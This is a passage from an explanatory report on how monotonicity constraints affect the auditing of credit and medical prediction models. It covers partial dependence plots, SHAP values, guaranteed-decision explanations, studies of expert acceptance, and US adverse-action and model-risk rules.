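An auditor who receives a model with a hard monotonicity constraint on debt doesn't have to test whether more debt can lower the predicted risk. The auditor still has to do most of the audit, including judging how large each effect is, how features trade off, and whether an unconstrained feature works against a constrained one. Constraints make these judgments easier if they make the usual charts and explanations more reliable, or if people find the resulting models easier to understand.

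### What the usual plots establish

A partial dependence plot can hide effects that go the wrong way. If each step up in debt raises predicted risk by 2 points for 70% of borrowers and lowers it by 1 point for the other 30%, the plot still rises by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points per step.

Plotting individual curves would expose a fault this common, but an analyst can miss rarer ones. If 1% of borrowers have a curve that falls somewhere, an analyst who plots 50 curves at random will miss all of them about 60% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 curves. Curves computed only at debt ratios of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on also can't show a dip between 42% and 48%.

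A hard constraint on debt keeps both kinds of plot from falling, so a partial dependence plot that does fall is a sign of a mistake in the software or its settings. An auditor cannot tell from a rising plot whether the direction is right, because the plot could not fall whatever the data contained. Flat stretches deserve more attention, since a constrained curve often goes flat where the data trend the other way. Comparing the model with an unconstrained one shows whether that has happened.

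Another common chart, which groups real borrowers by debt and plots the average prediction for each group, can make a monotone model appear to violate monotonicity. In the earlier example of a lender that lets people with high incomes borrow more, a model that predicts all four default rates correctly is monotone in debt. Yet its average prediction falls from 27.5% for low-debt borrowers to 13% for high-debt borrowers, while its partial dependence plot rises from 17.5% to 25%.

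### When SHAP values follow the required direction

SHAP values can have the same problem, depending on how the software calculates them. Yang and colleagues give the general formula for feature j in a model with p features:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|!(p − |S| − 1)!/p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of features other than j, including the empty set. The number v(S) is the average prediction given only the person's values for the features in S. Each term measures how much that average changes when the person's value for feature j is also given.

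The software needs a rule for filling in the unknown features, and one option is to draw them from a fixed background group, regardless of the person's known values. When a monotone feature changes, its SHAP value must then move in the constrained direction or stay the same. If a borrower's debt rises and their other features stay the same, every prediction that goes into v(S ∪ {debt}) rises or stays the same. The borrower's debt doesn't affect v(S), and all the weights are positive, so debt's SHAP value can't fall.

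The other option is to average only over people who share the known values. Adding a borrower's high debt to the known values then also changes the software's estimate of their income, so the proof fails. The table compares the two rules for the lender described above, using the whole population as the background.

| Income | Debt | Predicted risk | SHAP value of debt, fixed background | SHAP value of debt, conditional |
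|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 30% | −3.9 | +3.1 |
| Low | High | 40% | +4.9 | +0.9 |
| High | Low | 5% | −2.6 | +1.4 |
| High | High | 10% | +3.6 | −3.4 |

With two features, each SHAP value is the average of two differences. For a low-income borrower with low debt, debt's conditional SHAP value is ½(27.5 − 20.25) + ½(30 − 31) = 3.1, where 20.25% is the average prediction for everyone. The first difference is positive because low debt is a sign of low income here. With a fixed background, debt's SHAP value is ½(17.5 − 20.25) + ½(30 − 35) = −3.9. As debt rises, its conditional SHAP value falls at both income levels, even though the predicted risk goes up.

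Even with a fixed background, a scatter plot of a feature's SHAP values across people may not rise, because people also differ in other features. Suppose a score equals a borrower's debt level multiplied by their number of missed payments. In the background group, debt level averages 2, missed payments average 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Debt's SHAP value is 2.5 for someone with a debt level of 3 and four missed payments, but only 1 for someone with a debt level of 4 and none. An auditor seeing these two points might wrongly suspect a monotonicity violation.

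Limiting interactions makes SHAP values easier to check. In an additive model with a fixed background, a feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve minus the curve's average height, so a scatter plot of SHAP values against the feature retraces the curve. For a model with pairs, Yang and colleagues add half of each surface that includes the feature to the feature's own curve. With twenty features, each feature has one curve and at most 19 surfaces to read, whereas the general SHAP formula has 524,288 terms per feature.

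A wrong-way SHAP value is weak evidence that a constraint has failed. In the constrained bladder cancer model, Abbas and colleagues counted SHAP violations for six of the seven constrained features, up to 10.8% for age, although none of the predictions moved the wrong way. To check the direction, an auditor should change the feature and compare predictions.

### Reasons that guarantee a decision

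Another kind of explanation is a set of a person's feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) looks for a minimal set, meaning that the guarantee fails if any feature is removed.

To confirm that certain feature values guarantee a decision, an auditor of an arbitrary model may have to try every combination of the remaining features. If the model is monotone in every feature, the auditor needs only two predictions, one with all the remaining features at their lowest values and one with all of them at their highest. If the decision is the same both times, it is the same for every combination in between.

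Their example is a course grade. The score is the higher of two numbers, the mark for an optional project and 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 earns an A. A student with 10 on both the quiz and the exam, 5 for homework and no project scores 9.5. The method lets the marks vary one after another and keeps any that is needed.

| Marks allowed to vary | Lowest score | Highest score | Result |
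|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 6.5 (C) | 9.5 (A) | Quiz is needed |
| Exam | 3.5 (E) | 9.5 (A) | Exam is needed |
| Homework | 9 (A) | 10 (A) | Homework is not needed |
| Homework and project | 9 (A) | 10 (A) | Project is not needed |

The quiz and exam marks therefore guarantee the A. The method used eight predictions, two for each feature. Checking every combination of homework and project marks would take 121 predictions, even if all marks were whole numbers.

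Monotonicity also makes it easy to tell a refused borrower whether paying off debt alone could have changed the decision. The lender sets debt to its lowest possible value, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model once. If the result is still a refusal, no smaller reduction in debt would have helped. With a model whose score can both rise and fall as debt decreases, the lender would have to try every value.

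Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their program with Anchor, which looks for similar explanations by sampling. On bankruptcy risk data, Anchor needed an average of 1,217 predictions per case, while their program needed 24. In 64.1% of the cases, at least one possible combination of feature values matched Anchor's explanation but led to a different decision. On diabetes data, the figure was 18.8%. Some of those combinations may never occur in real life, so the failures matter most to an auditor who wants a guarantee.

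A decision can have several minimal reasons. Patients in the diabetes data had 5.6 on average, and which one the program finds first depends on the order in which it examines the features. A lender could therefore give a true reason but leave out one that the applicant would find more useful. Marques-Silva and colleagues' program listed every reason for the cases they tested. However, they prove that even deciding whether the number of reasons exceeds about half the number of features is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

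The larger obstacle is that the model must be monotone in every feature. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls monotonicity the most important assumption that makes explanations of this kind computable. Lenders' models rarely meet this requirement. Koklev, for instance, constrained only three of the eight features in the Lending Club data. An auditor could hold the other five at the applicant's values and apply the method to the three constrained features. The resulting explanation would still guarantee the decision, but it might include features that made no difference.

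### What experts made of constrained rules

These results concern what an auditor can calculate. There is little evidence on whether people understand constrained models better. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, studied rules that screen patients for early dementia using age, sex, education and answers to memory tests. One rule learned without constraints classified people as normal if they had more than five years of education, didn't know the date and couldn't name a nearby street, even though the last two conditions are signs of dementia.

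Rule sets learned without constraints averaged 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 pointed the wrong way. Those learned with constraints averaged 4.30 conditions, and none pointed the wrong way. Accuracy was 90.6% without constraints and 90.7% with them. It fell only to 88.1% when the researchers deliberately reversed every direction, so an auditor who looked at accuracy alone could easily have missed rules that made no medical sense.

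Two neurologists then rated 16 rule sets of each kind from 0 to 10 on how willing they would be to follow them, without being told which kind they were rating.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist who had worked on the project for a year | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist with no connection to it | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both neurologists preferred the constrained rules, and the number of violations predicted their ratings better than rule length did. Neither preference is likely to be due to chance, but two people can't show what neurologists in general would prefer. One of them knew that the project aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The independent neurologist remained mostly unwilling to use even the constrained rules.

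*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2018), the online edition of a 2001 article by Pazzani and colleagues, added a second data set, on the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were again more willing, on average, to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others. In the much later prostate cancer study, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, clinicians chose the constrained model no more often than chance. The results may differ because Pazzani's experts could read the rules' conditions, while the clinicians saw only SHAP charts for individual patients.

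Willingness to use a rule is also a poor measure of how well someone can audit it. Experts may welcome a rule because it agrees with their beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. A better test would be to plant faults in constrained and unconstrained models and count how many reviewers find, which none of these three studies did. Yang and colleagues describe the charts of their constrained credit model as less jumpy and easier to interpret, but that is their own judgment. They also limited each feature to 20 bins, which removes jumps even without a monotonicity constraint.

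### Giving reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses a completed application to notify the applicant within 30 days. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The reasons must be the main ones, and they must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

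According to *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, an archived Consumer Financial Protection Bureau post, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Applicants who see "debt-to-income ratio" on a notice will assume that theirs was too high. Because of the dip in the loan model, an applicant at 40% could be wrong about that. A monotonicity constraint rules this out. Lowering the ratio might not be enough to get the loan, but it can't raise the predicted risk if nothing else changes.

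The constraint doesn't determine which features appear on the notice. Suppose the lender in the SHAP example refuses a low-income borrower with low debt and lists every feature whose SHAP value raised the risk. Under the conditional rule, debt contributes +3.1 points, so it would be listed as a reason for refusal even though it is already low. With a fixed background, debt contributes −3.9 points and isn't listed. More generally, with a fixed background, debt never counts against anyone whose debt is at or below the lowest level in the background group. A lender that wants its reasons to match the direction set by the constraint therefore needs a suitable method of choosing reasons as well as the constraint itself.

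The rules around these notices were changing in 2026. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that a circular of May 5, 2026 keeps lenders that use machine learning fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. An older circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), is now labeled "archived". The Bureau has also eliminated or narrowed three long-standing protections in Regulation B, and two organizations sued over the changes on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Congress put the right to specific reasons in the Act itself, so changing the regulation can't abolish it.

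A decision can be unfair even when the reasons given for it are accurate. In November, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A constraint that longer employment never raises the predicted risk would not reveal such a proxy. State rules may also bring more models under review. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's new AI rules expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services.

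### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors are separately concerned that a faulty model could cause a bank financial losses. On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on this risk and withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to boosted trees that score loans. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank therefore can't justify monotonicity constraints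 by claiming this guidance requires them.

Constraints can still help a bank follow the guidance. Under the guidance, reviewers should assess a model's design, including its assumptions and the judgments behind it. A list of required directions gives them specific assumptions to challenge. Where a theoretical review is impractical, the guidance suggests interpretability measures or comparisons with other models. It also recommends checking expert judgment against actual outcomes when a design relies heavily on it. A bank could also fit an unconstrained version of the model and examine the borrowers for whom the two versions disagree most. If the unconstrained version predicts those borrowers' defaults better on new data, one of the required directions may be wrong.

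Banks often buy models from vendors that keep the code and data secret, but the guidance still expects banks to validate these models. To confirm that such a model's output always moves in the promised direction as a constrained input increases, a bank needs either evidence of how the vendor trained the model or access to the model.
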